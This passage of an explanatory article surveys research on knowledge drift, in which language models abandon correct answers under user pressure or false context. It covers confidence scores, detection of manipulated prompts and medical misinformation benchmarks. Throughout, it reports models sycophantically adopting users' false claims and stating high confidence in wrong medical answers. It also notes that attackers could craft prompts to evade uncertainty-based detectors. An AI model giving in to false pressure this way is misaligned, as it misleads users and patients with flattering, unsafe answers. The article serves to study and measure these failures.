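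The wording and timing of the pressure also affected the results. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when the four messages came over several turns than when they all came in the last one. By the Bayesian standard, this shouldn't matter, because the claims are the same. In another experiment, twelve alternative phrasings of a single challenge lowered adoption in three models by an average of 13.2 to 29.0 points compared with the researchers' standard phrasing. Llama 3.2 3B's 8.0% recovery rate was measured with a particularly forceful script. When the user disagreed more tentatively, the model returned to the right answer in 32 of 47 cases in the same conversation and 39 of 47 in a new one.

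All eight models were small and ran with their weights compressed to lower precision. Compression may not explain much of the effect, because Llama's result was nearly the same at higher precision in one experiment on how the conversation history presents the false claim. Size may matter more. Six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, adopted the false answer on only 4.0% to 21.6% of eligible questions. Of the 87 cases in which they adopted it, they later gave the correct answer in the same conversation in 79 and in a new conversation in 75. Dutta and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models.

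### Lasting change or passing effect

Results from new conversations suggest that drift is an effect of context. After adopting a false answer, the small models gave the right answer in a new conversation in 78.5% to 97.5% of cases. The remaining failures aren't evidence of a lasting change, because the weights stayed the same and a model can miss a question on one attempt that it answers correctly on another.

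Within a conversation, though, a model can keep favoring a wrong answer after the user stops arguing for it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions. A simulated user argued for a wrong option with increasing force, then asked the model to ignore that pressure. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many fields, Mistral-7B initially gave the wrong option a probability of 0.09. This rose to 0.92 under pressure and fell only to 0.75 after the request to ignore it. Qwen2.5-7B recovered almost fully on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the probability went from 0.10 to 0.93 and back to 0.11. On MMLU-Pro, however, its probability for the wrong option started at 0.08 and was still 0.34 after the request.

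Seven models and two tests gave 14 combinations. Asking the model to ignore the pressure restored its original behaviour in 2 of them, and an admission by the user that the claim was wrong also restored it in 2. Removing the history restored it in all 14. To count as restored, accuracy and several measures of probability had to return close to their original values, so some of the failures were partial recoveries. In five combinations with large lasting effects, Shnaidman also removed the messages in stages. The average excess probability on the wrong option was 0.46 with the full history, 0.28 without the two most forceful turns, and 0.001 without any of the messages.

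The model's own replies could explain some of this, since a model that has already stated a false answer may stick to it for consistency. Shnaidman's experiment can't separate that effect from the user's pressure. Dutta and colleagues provide some evidence that the user's claims matter more. In 167 saved conversations, models repeated the false answer 70 times when the history presented it as an assertion, but only 13 times when it appeared as an unverified quotation. When they compared different versions of the model's own reply, the results were consistent with an effect of less than 10 points either way. But the quotation also works as a warning, so the 57-case difference isn't due to the user's pressure alone.

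Knowledge drift is therefore temporary, but it can last as long as the text that caused it stays in the context. A new conversation is a useful test of whether the model can still give the right answer. The test is less reassuring for products that save notes from one conversation and add them to the next, because the false statement could return with the notes. Shnaidman's experiments didn't cover such systems.

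## Why confidence scores miss these errors

Operators can't keep every false statement out of the context, so they may rely on a confidence score to catch the wrong answers that result. Usually, the system gives the user an answer if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains or refers the question to a person or a stronger model. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that overconfidence is a concern wherever such thresholds determine what people review.

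How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) gives a right answer +1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so answering beats abstaining when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer scored −9, the average would be p − 9(1 − p), and answering would be better only when p is above 90%. Both thresholds are right only if the confidence score is calibrated, and a false statement in the context can make it miscalibrated.

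### Where the score comes from

There are four main signals, and they require different kinds of access to the model.

The Munich group's three uncertainty measures are based on token probabilities, which a model computes for every answer but researchers can use only if the provider releases them. OpenAI's interface gave Fastowski and colleagues the probabilities of only the ten most likely tokens at each position. It gave no token probabilities for GPT-5 to Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, whose *When Confidence Fails* (2026) studies overconfidence in medical questions.

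An operator can get a stated confidence by asking the model for a percentage, which requires only text output from the provider. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) report in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that some industry systems already use this method. But they also found that subtle changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can distort the stated confidence and change the answer, and that common defences were mostly ineffective or made the problem worse.

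To measure agreement, the operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and checks how often the answers match. This works with any model that accepts repeated queries, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. A common version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning, so that "Kubrick" and "Stanley Kubrick" count as the same answer. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), two answers belong to the same group if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. If p꜀ is the share of samples in group c, then

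Semantic entropy = −Σ꜀ p꜀ ln p꜀

Eight samples of "Kubrick" and two of "Hitchcock" give 0.50, while ten matching samples give 0, whether or not they are right.

Probes are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Many leading providers don't offer access to those activations, so probes are mainly an option for developers and people running open models. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared probes with simpler scores using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the average log probability of the tokens reached 0.591 and the best probe 0.794. On TriviaQA the gap was much smaller, with 0.774 for log probability and 0.812 for the best probe.

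These comparisons used questions without added context, so the probes' advantage might disappear when the prompt includes a false statement. The earlier Minerva-7B experiment gives some reason to think it would persist, because the true answer usually remained readable inside the model after it answered wrongly.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers often summarise calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N answers into bins by confidence and compare the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence:

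ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Most studies use ten bins, but two are enough to show how the calculation works.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 95%, and 54 of those (90%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70%, and 24 of those (60%) are right.

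ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07

Suppose false statements now flip half the right answers in each bin while confidence stays the same. Accuracy falls to 45% and 30%.

ECE = 0.6 × |0.45 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.70| = 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, observed a milder version of this in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They gave the models a passage containing the right answer, then added two passages supporting a wrong one. Average stated confidence stayed about level, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 31.6% of its starting value in the first model and 35.1% in the second. When the added passages were irrelevant and supported no answer, average confidence increased.

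A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a confidence threshold will filter out wrong answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has an ECE of 0, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures that separation, and in the same experiment it fell by 9.1% and 16.1%.

### What gets past a threshold

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The confidence threshold catches 70 of the 100 errors, so the other 30 reach the user.

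Now suppose 100 of the questions carry a false statement. The model would have answered 90 of these correctly, but the false statements make 45 of those answers wrong, and 36 of the 45 stay above the threshold. If 30 ordinary errors still get through, 66 errors reach the user in total. The threshold catches only 9 of the 45 flipped answers (20%), compared with 70% of the ordinary errors.

The operator might not notice the extra errors, because the number of referrals barely changes. Suppose the threshold also holds back one in nine right answers. Before the false statements, the system refers 70 wrong answers and 100 right ones, 170 in all. Afterwards it refers 79 wrong and 95 right, 174 in all. But the error rate among the answers that users see rises from 30 in 830 (3.6%) to 66 in 826 (8.0%).

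Raising the threshold would help only if flipped answers tended to have lower scores than correct ones. If both have similar scores, a higher threshold withholds correct answers at about the same rate as flipped answers.

How many flips stay above the threshold depends on the model. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) added a false expert claim to 1,302 multiple-choice questions. In the medical ones, for instance, an "experienced physician" was confident that a wrong option was right. On average, GPT-4's probability for the suggested wrong option rose by 0.69 and its probability for the right option fell by 0.51. With changes this large, a threshold on token probabilities would probably have missed many of the errors.

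GPT-4 adopted the expert's wrong answer on 80% of the questions, but GPT-5 did so on only 4%. (These aren't flip rates, because they include questions that the models got wrong without the claim.) The invented example would greatly exaggerate the effect of a bare expert claim on GPT-5. It may be more accurate for other kinds of false context, since Lai and Huang's news-style passages misled GPT-5.1 much more often than 4% of the time.

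### Confidence when information is missing

A model can also be overconfident when its input lacks something it needs. In August 2026, Tahermazandarani and colleagues reported testing five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. The models had to choose an option and state their confidence. In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced the right option with one saying there was not enough information to determine the answer.

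They measured the unsafe confident error rate, which is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly with high confidence:

Unsafe confident error rate = (wrong answers with confidence above 0.8) / (all questions)

| Model | Unsafe confident errors, right option present | Abstained after its removal | Unsafe confident errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
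| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 22.2% | 15.6% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o after the removal, but it was less confident in its wrong answers. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have caught about 77% of them, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and almost none for Mistral-7B. The LLaMA-3 figure calls for some caution because it is higher than the 79.8% rate of wrong answers the paper reports for that model.

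The removal test is somewhat artificial. It removed the correct option but left enough information in the question to work out the answer, so "insufficient information" wasn't strictly true. Choosing the nearest remaining option with moderate confidence might be a reasonable response to such a faulty question, but Mistral-7B's average confidence of 99.7% is harder to justify.

The researchers also added warnings that clinical details might be missing, this time with the right option present. Even the strongest warning lowered average stated confidence by only about 0.01 to 0.04. The researchers treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but it isn't clear that confidence should have fallen much, since no details were actually missing and accuracy barely changed.

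How confident a model appears can depend heavily on which signal is used. After the removal, LLaMA-3 stated an average confidence of 97.0%, but the average token probability of its chosen option was 28.0%, close to the 25% that an even split across four options would give. Unless the low figure comes from how the researchers extracted the probabilities, the model reported near-certainty while its probabilities hardly favoured any option. GPT-4o's two figures were much closer, at 86.3% and 88.3%.

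### Can uncertainty reveal a manipulated prompt?

Even if a confidence threshold lets wrong answers through, unusual uncertainty might still indicate that someone has tampered with the prompt. The Munich group has published two seemingly opposite conclusions about whether it does.

*Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation* rejects using a model's uncertainty to detect misinformation, because repeating a falsehood lowers that uncertainty. The paper acknowledges that a rise in uncertainty could reveal a falsehood stated only once.

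In their November 2025 follow-up, Fastowski and colleagues found that uncertainty could separate manipulated prompts from ordinary ones fairly well. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own. They then attacked these questions by telling the model to give a wrong answer, or by putting either a false fact or an unrelated one before the question.

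Classifiers trained separately for each model on the entropy, perplexity and token probability of its answers had an average AUROC of 94.8% for the instruction to answer wrongly, 86.7% for the false fact and 89% for the unrelated fact. A single classifier for all three attacks did worse.

Average entropy helps explain these differences. On TriviaQA, the instruction to answer wrongly raised Mistral-7B's entropy from 0.23 to 0.73, while a false fact raised it only to 0.25. On Natural Questions, the false fact lowered it from 0.34 to 0.30. In Phi-3.5-mini, a false fact lowered average entropy on all three datasets. A detector that flags only high entropy would therefore do badly against false facts in these models. The classifiers could use more complicated patterns, such as unusually low uncertainty or a combination of the three measures.

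The two findings can both be true. The follow-up inserted each false fact only once, the case where the 2024 paper allowed that uncertainty might help. It didn't test repetition, which was why the 2024 paper rejected uncertainty as a signal. The 2024 paper also looked for a rise in average uncertainty, while the follow-up trained a separate classifier for each model on examples of the attack. Such a classifier might even learn to recognise the unusually low uncertainty that repetition produces. But it might also raise many false alarms, because models are very certain when they answer easy questions correctly.

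There are also reasons to expect worse results in a live system. The researchers balanced their data by generating synthetic examples, and the paper doesn't say whether they did this before or after setting aside the test data. If they did it before, some test examples may have closely resembled training examples, which would inflate the scores. The researchers also warn that attackers could design prompts to avoid spikes in uncertainty.

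Most prompts in ordinary use also contain no attack. In another invented example, a detector catches 80% of attacked prompts and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary ones, roughly consistent with an AUROC in the high eighties. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks, it raises 80 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms are true. Some of the true alarms would be for questions the model still answered correctly, because the classifiers predict whether a prompt contains an attack, not whether the answer is wrong.

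Uncertainty is therefore useful evidence about attacks that resemble the training examples, but the follow-up doesn't justify relying on it alone to protect users.

### Why repeated samples agree on the error

If a model is guessing, ten answers sampled from it will probably vary, and the disagreement is a useful warning. But if the prompt contains a false statement, all ten answers are conditioned on it, so they are no more independent as evidence than the copied sentences in the earlier Bayesian example.

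Suppose the Hitchcock sentence makes the model answer "Hitchcock" with a probability of 95%. The chance that all ten sampled answers are "Hitchcock" is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and in that case semantic entropy would be 0. Taking more samples would only estimate the 95% more precisely.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla tested this kind of situation with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b, an Arabic-centred model. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages to contain plausible errors. Each model answered every question without a passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one, 15 times each. With the misleading passage, the share of right answers per question clustered near zero, so the models were often wrong on nearly every attempt. The researchers counted right answers, not matching ones, so this doesn't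 prove that the models gave the same wrong answer each time. But token-level uncertainty stayed low where a passage had turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 random samples all express the same wrong answer. A model that has learned a misconception can also make such errors without being given a false statement. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 for other errors. It also cites a test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed.

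Token probability could in principle catch some of these errors. As *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out, a model can give the same answer every time while assigning low probability to the words it uses. Token probability is less promising for detecting knowledge drift, because a false statement can contain the words of the wrong answer and make them more probable.

### Comparing answers with and without the context

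Since the context causes the error, an operator could ask the question once with the context and once without it. If the answer changes from "Kubrick" to "Hitchcock", the context has probably affected it, although answers can also vary between runs. Repeating both versions would help to distinguish the context's effect from this variation. Unlike repeated sampling with the same prompt, this comparison can expose a falsehood in the context even when it affects every sample.

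Comparing a model's answers with and without the context doesn't show which answer is right. *MemToC* (2026), a test of conflicts between a model's memory and a tool's output, distinguishes four cases: both sources may be right, only the memory, only the tool, or neither. When neither is right, the model should point out the conflict and abstain. The test can separate these cases because it has verified answers, which a live system lacks. A comparison also gives no warning if the model already believed the falsehood, because both answers will then be the same. Some questions, such as what a patient's latest blood test shows, can't be answered without the context.

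Measuring how strongly the two answers disagree doesn't show which one is right. One common measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the model's probabilities with and without the context. It is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of probabilities gives the same number. Pham Van and Tran point out that the value can therefore be the same when a wrong context contradicts a correct memory as when a correct context corrects a wrong memory.

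The test used questions about Wikidata facts and changed only the context given with each question. For Llama-3.1-8B, divergence was somewhat higher with wrong contexts than with right ones. But among the wrong contexts, it averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't, a difference well within the margin of error.

Treating disagreement as a reason to trust the context can lead to more wrong answers. The AdaCAD method shifts the model's answer further towards the context as divergence grows. Pham Van and Tran examined 267 cases in which Llama knew the answer but received a wrong context. Llama answered wrongly in 19.9% of them without AdaCAD and 69.7% with it, mainly because the method turned abstentions into wrong answers. When the context was right, AdaCAD scored better than any other method they tested.

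To choose between the two answers, a system also needs an estimate of how often its contexts are right. This estimate is a prior, like the reader's starting odds in the Kubrick example, though those odds were on the memory being right.

On their argument, symmetric divergence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds that the context is right. In an invented example, a hospital's checked guideline library is right nine times as often as the model when they conflict, while an open web forum is right only a third as often. Without other evidence about the claim, the context should then be the more likely to be right in the hospital, and the model's memory on the forum.

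Pham Van and Tran built a system that combines such a prior with separate evidence about what the model knows. When they set the prior to the true share of correct contexts, the system beat the best existing method by up to 26 points on a score that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The advantage disappeared when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. An operator would also have to estimate the prior from past questions, and an estimate from ordinary use could be badly wrong for a question that an attacker targets.

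## Medicine

Medical questions often come with context, such as a case history, a hospital protocol or something the patient has read online. The best models now score at expert level on medical licensing exams, but exam questions supply accurate context, so a high score doesn't show how a model handles false context. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, found that models don't reliably refuse illogical medical requests, even when they have the knowledge to identify the flaw.

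Larger studies from 2026 have measured how often false medical context misleads models. The rates range from under 1% to over 60%, largely because the tests differ in who makes the false claim and what the model must do with the claim.

### One misleading sentence

MedMisBench, which Zhou and colleagues released in June 2026, is the broadest of these tests. It contains 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing collections. Most are exam-style, and about a fifth, all in Chinese, follow patients through the stages of their care.

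To build the test, the researchers first had a language model discard questions that no natural-sounding falsehood would fit. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a true sentence supporting the right option of each question and a false sentence supporting each wrong one, which produced 48,889 false sentences. They are of five kinds:

- A reversed relationship or sequence, such as a protocol that requires an antibiotic before the scan that should confirm the infection.
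- A wrong threshold, such as a rule that heart attack patients should get the drug metoprolol whenever their systolic blood pressure stays above 90.
- A misread clue, in which a real symptom in the case supposedly points to the wrong disease.
- An irrelevant detail, such as a recent blister on the eyelid that makes a patient suspect a herpes infection of the eye.
- An invented exception, such as a father's claim that the mother's recent vaccination means the family doesn't need preventive antibiotics.

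Each question also presents its added sentences as statements with no source, as something a patient believes or claims, or as statements from an authority such as a guideline or discharge note.

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, giving 11 configurations. They asked each question alone and then with a single false sentence. Mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the mean flip rate was 51.5%. The targeted flip rate was 45.4%, so nearly nine in ten of the lost answers went to the option the false sentence supported.

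In a second version of the test, the prompt included the sentences for all the options, including the true one. Mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added context, but the models no longer gave the right answer to 18.7% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. The last column of the table gives the flip rates for this version.

| Model and reasoning effort | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one false sentence | Flip rate | Targeted flip rate | Flip rate with the true sentence included |
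|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9% | 47.8% | 39.6% | 36.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 34.4% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 70.3% | 43.2% | 42.6% | 38.4% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 36.9% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 83.1% | 32.6% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 8.0% |
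| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 71.0% | 47.4% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 54.7% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 46.0% | 52.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest clean accuracy, so lack of medical knowledge can't explain why it also had one of the highest flip rates. A general inability to reject falsehoods can't explain it either, because the model lost only 7% to 8% of its right answers when the true sentence appeared among the false ones. The added sentences in that version contradict each other, so the model has to choose between them. Peng and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they put a true passage beside a false one.

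MedGemma, which Google built for medical use, did badly in both versions. After a single false sentence, about 30% of its flips went to an option the sentence didn't support, as did about 30% of Qwen3.6-27B's. These flips look more like general instability than acceptance of the falsehood.

Some of the flips may not be mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' clinical panel checked 89 of the questions and judged that the original answer clearly remained the best in 84.3% of them. In the others, the added sentence may have made a different answer reasonable, as a genuine local protocol sometimes would. Such questions can't account for most of the flips. Even if 15.7% of all the questions were faulty and every faulty question counted as a flip, the flip rate on the sound questions would still be about 42%.

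### Who makes the claim

The flip rate depended heavily on the source of the false sentence. The mean was 69.5% when the sentence came from an authority, 65.2% when it had no source and 18.5% when it came from a patient. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 94.1% of questions after a false claim from an authority, but on only 13.9% after one from a patient.

The source itself seems to cause this difference, because the researchers assigned sources to questions at random. They also swapped the sources for 600 questions and retested three of the models. The patients' claims remained far less effective than the others.

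Sentences with no source did nearly as much damage as those attributed to an authority. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at medium effort, flipped more often after an unsourced sentence than after one from an authority. Models may therefore accept medical statements by default, except those from patients, rather than defer to authority. That exception is often sensible, since a patient's theory about a diagnosis is weaker evidence than a hospital guideline. It would be less sensible if it also made models ignore what patients know best, such as which drugs they have already taken.

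Omar and colleagues approached the question of sources differently in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. As the researchers' own institution explains in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they used three kinds of material:

- real hospital discharge notes to which they had added one made-up recommendation
- common health myths from Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked

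Language models accepted misinformation more often from discharge notes than from social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms, and several models treated this as ordinary advice.

This comparison is less controlled than the one in MedMisBench because the claims differed as well as the sources. The models' training data probably contains many rebuttals of a common Reddit myth, while a recommendation that researchers have just invented has none.

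The researchers also tested the effect of rhetoric by posing each prompt once in neutral wording and ten times with a named logical fallacy, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim, perhaps because bad arguments are easy to notice. Appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made models more likely to accept it, according to HealthManagement.org's summary, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*.

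Published figures for the study's size differ. Mount Sinai gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while a commentary on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters and HealthExec also give 20 models, so the larger figures are probably correct for the published study.

In these two studies, the false claim came mainly from the material given to the model. In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), the claim came from the user, and the study varied who the user claimed to be. It used 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection based on the health websites of the US National Institutes of Health. A language model wrote a plausible false claim about each question, and a licensed physician checked that the claims were false.

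The researchers tested five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, under 48 combinations of conditions, repeating each ten times for a total of 1.2 million trials. In some trials, the user challenged the model's correct answer with a false claim. The models adopted the false claim in 9.01% of cases when the user said they were a physician, 8.15% for a medical student, 5.77% for a nurse and 5.05% for a layperson.

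The prompts change both the person's role and the source of the claim, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The physician says "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that", while the layperson says "I read online that", so the layperson both has less expertise and cites a worse source. The medical student refers to coursework and the nurse to clinical experience, which might explain why the student was more persuasive than the nurse.

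### Before or after the first answer

Ping and colleagues also varied when the false claim appeared. The models adopted it more often when the user asked a neutral question and then used the claim to challenge a correct answer (6.99% of cases) than when the user included it in the first question (2.53%).

Three things weaken that conclusion. First, half of the trials gave the model the verified answer, which helped much more with first questions than with later challenges. In the trials without it, the failure rates were 7.80% for challenges and 3.73% for first questions, a ratio of 2.1 rather than 2.8. Second, the scoring was stricter on challenges. A model failed a challenge if it adopted the false claim or substantially retreated from its right answer, but it failed a first question only if its answer was wrong and matched the false claim. Third, as Ping and colleagues acknowledge, a 2025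 study called SycEval used the same question collection with three commercial models and found the opposite pattern.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave in to 14.12% of challenges, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.41%. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the five models that did worse on first questions (0.81%) than on challenges. It judged every trial, including its own, but its verdicts agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 480.

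The most surprising result is that fabricated evidence made falsehoods more persuasive in first questions but less persuasive in challenges. When the user cited a made-up journal article, the rate of adoption rose from 1.99% with no evidence to 2.53% in first questions, and fell from 8.69% to 6.63% in challenges. When the user instead claimed that experts and a clinical guideline from an invented organisation supported the falsehood, the rates were 3.08% in first questions and 5.67% in challenges.

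Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of two of the models. When the user cited fabricated evidence to challenge an earlier answer, 24.1% of the sentences in that reasoning assessed the user and the evidence, compared with 18.2% when the evidence came with the first question. The researchers suggest that a model has to answer the question and assess the evidence at once when it receives them together, but that a model that has already answered can focus on the evidence and is more likely to identify the citation as implausible.

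That is plausible, but the prompts differed in more than the evidence. Challenges without evidence ended with a question about whether the model was sure of its previous answer, while those with evidence included a request to reconsider. "Are you sure?" may be more likely to make a model change its answer. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer after 7.91% of challenges without evidence and 12.55% of those that cited an article.

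### False rules and impossible treatments

In MedMisBench, invented exceptions had the highest mean flip rate, at 64.1%, followed by wrong thresholds at 60.9%, reversed relationships at 53.4% and misread clues at 50.4%. Irrelevant details had a much lower rate, at 20.9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous falsehoods fabricate the rules behind a clinical decision.

An invented rule might be effective because it changes what the model does with facts it has understood correctly. A model can read a patient's blood pressure correctly and still choose the wrong drug if it accepts a false statement about when to give that drug. But unlike the sources, the kinds of falsehood weren't assigned at random. An invented exception requires a question about treatment, for example, while an irrelevant detail requires a long case description. Some of the difference between 64.1% and 20.9%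 may therefore come from differences between the questions.

False claims in MedMisBench had to be plausible. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested what happens when they are absurd. Their test, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions that ask whether a treatment produces a higher or lower outcome than an alternative, or no difference. Each question comes with reports of the randomised trials that medical experts used to answer it. The researchers replaced the name of the treatment, in the question and throughout the trial reports, with one of four things:

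- a meaningless word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment for something else, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

This produced 809 altered questions, which the nine models could answer with "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". When given only the question, the models sometimes treated the strange interventions as doubtful, but when given the altered trial reports too, they mostly answered as though the treatments were real. Even when the models were told to be sceptical, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. When the treatment was toxic, up to 80% of the responses gave no indication that anything was wrong. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did the one model with additional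 medical training.

To see how a model comes to accept an absurd treatment, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish treatments from everyday objects in Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations. When the trial reports described a toaster as the treatment, the probe at first classified the toaster as an object, but after about six mentions it consistently classified it as a treatment. Mentioning a toaster in randomly chosen medical sentences didn't have this effect, so the change seems to depend on text that presents the toaster as a treatment.

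MedCounterFact doesn't measure knowledge drift in the strict sense, because there was no correct answer for the models to abandon. Many of its questions also begin with "Given these studies", which could be read literally as a request to report what the studies found. Mo and colleagues accept that models should generally follow the evidence they receive, and don't claim to know exactly where that should stop. But a model can summarise a study and still warn the reader about it, as a doctor surely would if a trial recommended heroin at a toxic dose.

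### Longer reasoning

Zhou and colleagues tested four of the MedMisBench models at two levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning improved clean accuracy for all four. It lowered the flip rate by 3.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but raised it by 3.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

With more reasoning, Flash-Lite's accuracy across all questions after a false sentence fell from 47.4% to 37.2%. Its flip rate also rose, but that alone could be misleading, because the model answered more questions correctly at the start, and those additional answers may have been the easiest to overturn.

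Nobody has shown why, but a model that reasons for longer may work through the consequences of a false rule more carefully and arrive at the wrong option with a better argument for it. The other two studies are consistent with reasoning having a mixed effect. In Mo and colleagues' test, the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B was only slightly more likely than the ordinary version to notice an implausible treatment. Three of the five models that Ping and colleagues tested write out their reasoning. Two of those three gave in to challenges least often of the five, and the third gave in most often.

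The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Ping and colleagues found that when more than 40% of a model's reasoning after a challenge concerned its own earlier answer, it adopted the false claim in about 77% of cases, compared with less than 2% when little of the reasoning did. This doesn't show that discussing the earlier answer causes the error, since a model that is already changing its answer would naturally discuss the old one.

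### How harmful the wrong answers are

The panel that checked the MedMisBench questions also reviewed the models' responses to 89 of them. In 34 cases, or 38.2%, the final answer was wrong, the response relied on the false sentence and the potential harm was serious. In another 41 cases, the answer was wrong but the potential harm was low or moderate. Only five responses gave the right answer and rejected the falsehood, and the other nine were mixed.

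At least 75 of the 89 answers (84%) were therefore wrong, far more than a random sample should contain. The responses came from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their higher reasoning settings. On the full benchmark, those three models answered about 57% of the questions wrongly after one false sentence. The review left out the Chinese questions and used a different mix of the rest, but adjusting for that raises the expected share to only about 61%, or 54 of 89.

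Zhou and colleagues describe the sampling as random, but they also call the five successful responses recoveries after a "clean-to-injected flip", which suggests that the selection favoured questions a model had already failed. Whatever the reason, the sample contains too many failures for 38.2% to be a rate per question.

Of the 75 wrong answers, 34 (45%) were potentially very harmful. If those 75 were typical of the three models' errors, about a quarter of all the questions with a misleading sentence would get a potentially very harmful answer (45% of the 57% answered wrongly).

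Even that estimate depends on how the researchers combined the ratings. Two reviewers rated most of the cases, and when they disagreed the researchers used the more cautious judgment. Averaging the ratings lowers the share of seriously harmful responses from 38.2% to 33.7%, and requiring both reviewers to agree lowers it to 20.2%. In the cases with two reviewers, both gave the same score for potential harm 62.5% of the time. The reviewers had practiced for an average of only three years after qualifying.

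The review considered what could happen if someone acted on the response, but in a hospital, a pharmacist or senior doctor might catch the error first. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test how often clinicians choose the wrong option after reading the same false sentence, so their results don't show whether such sentences mislead the models more often than they mislead the clinicians who might use them.

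### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares the lowest and highest rates for individual models, or for individual configurations in MedMisBench.

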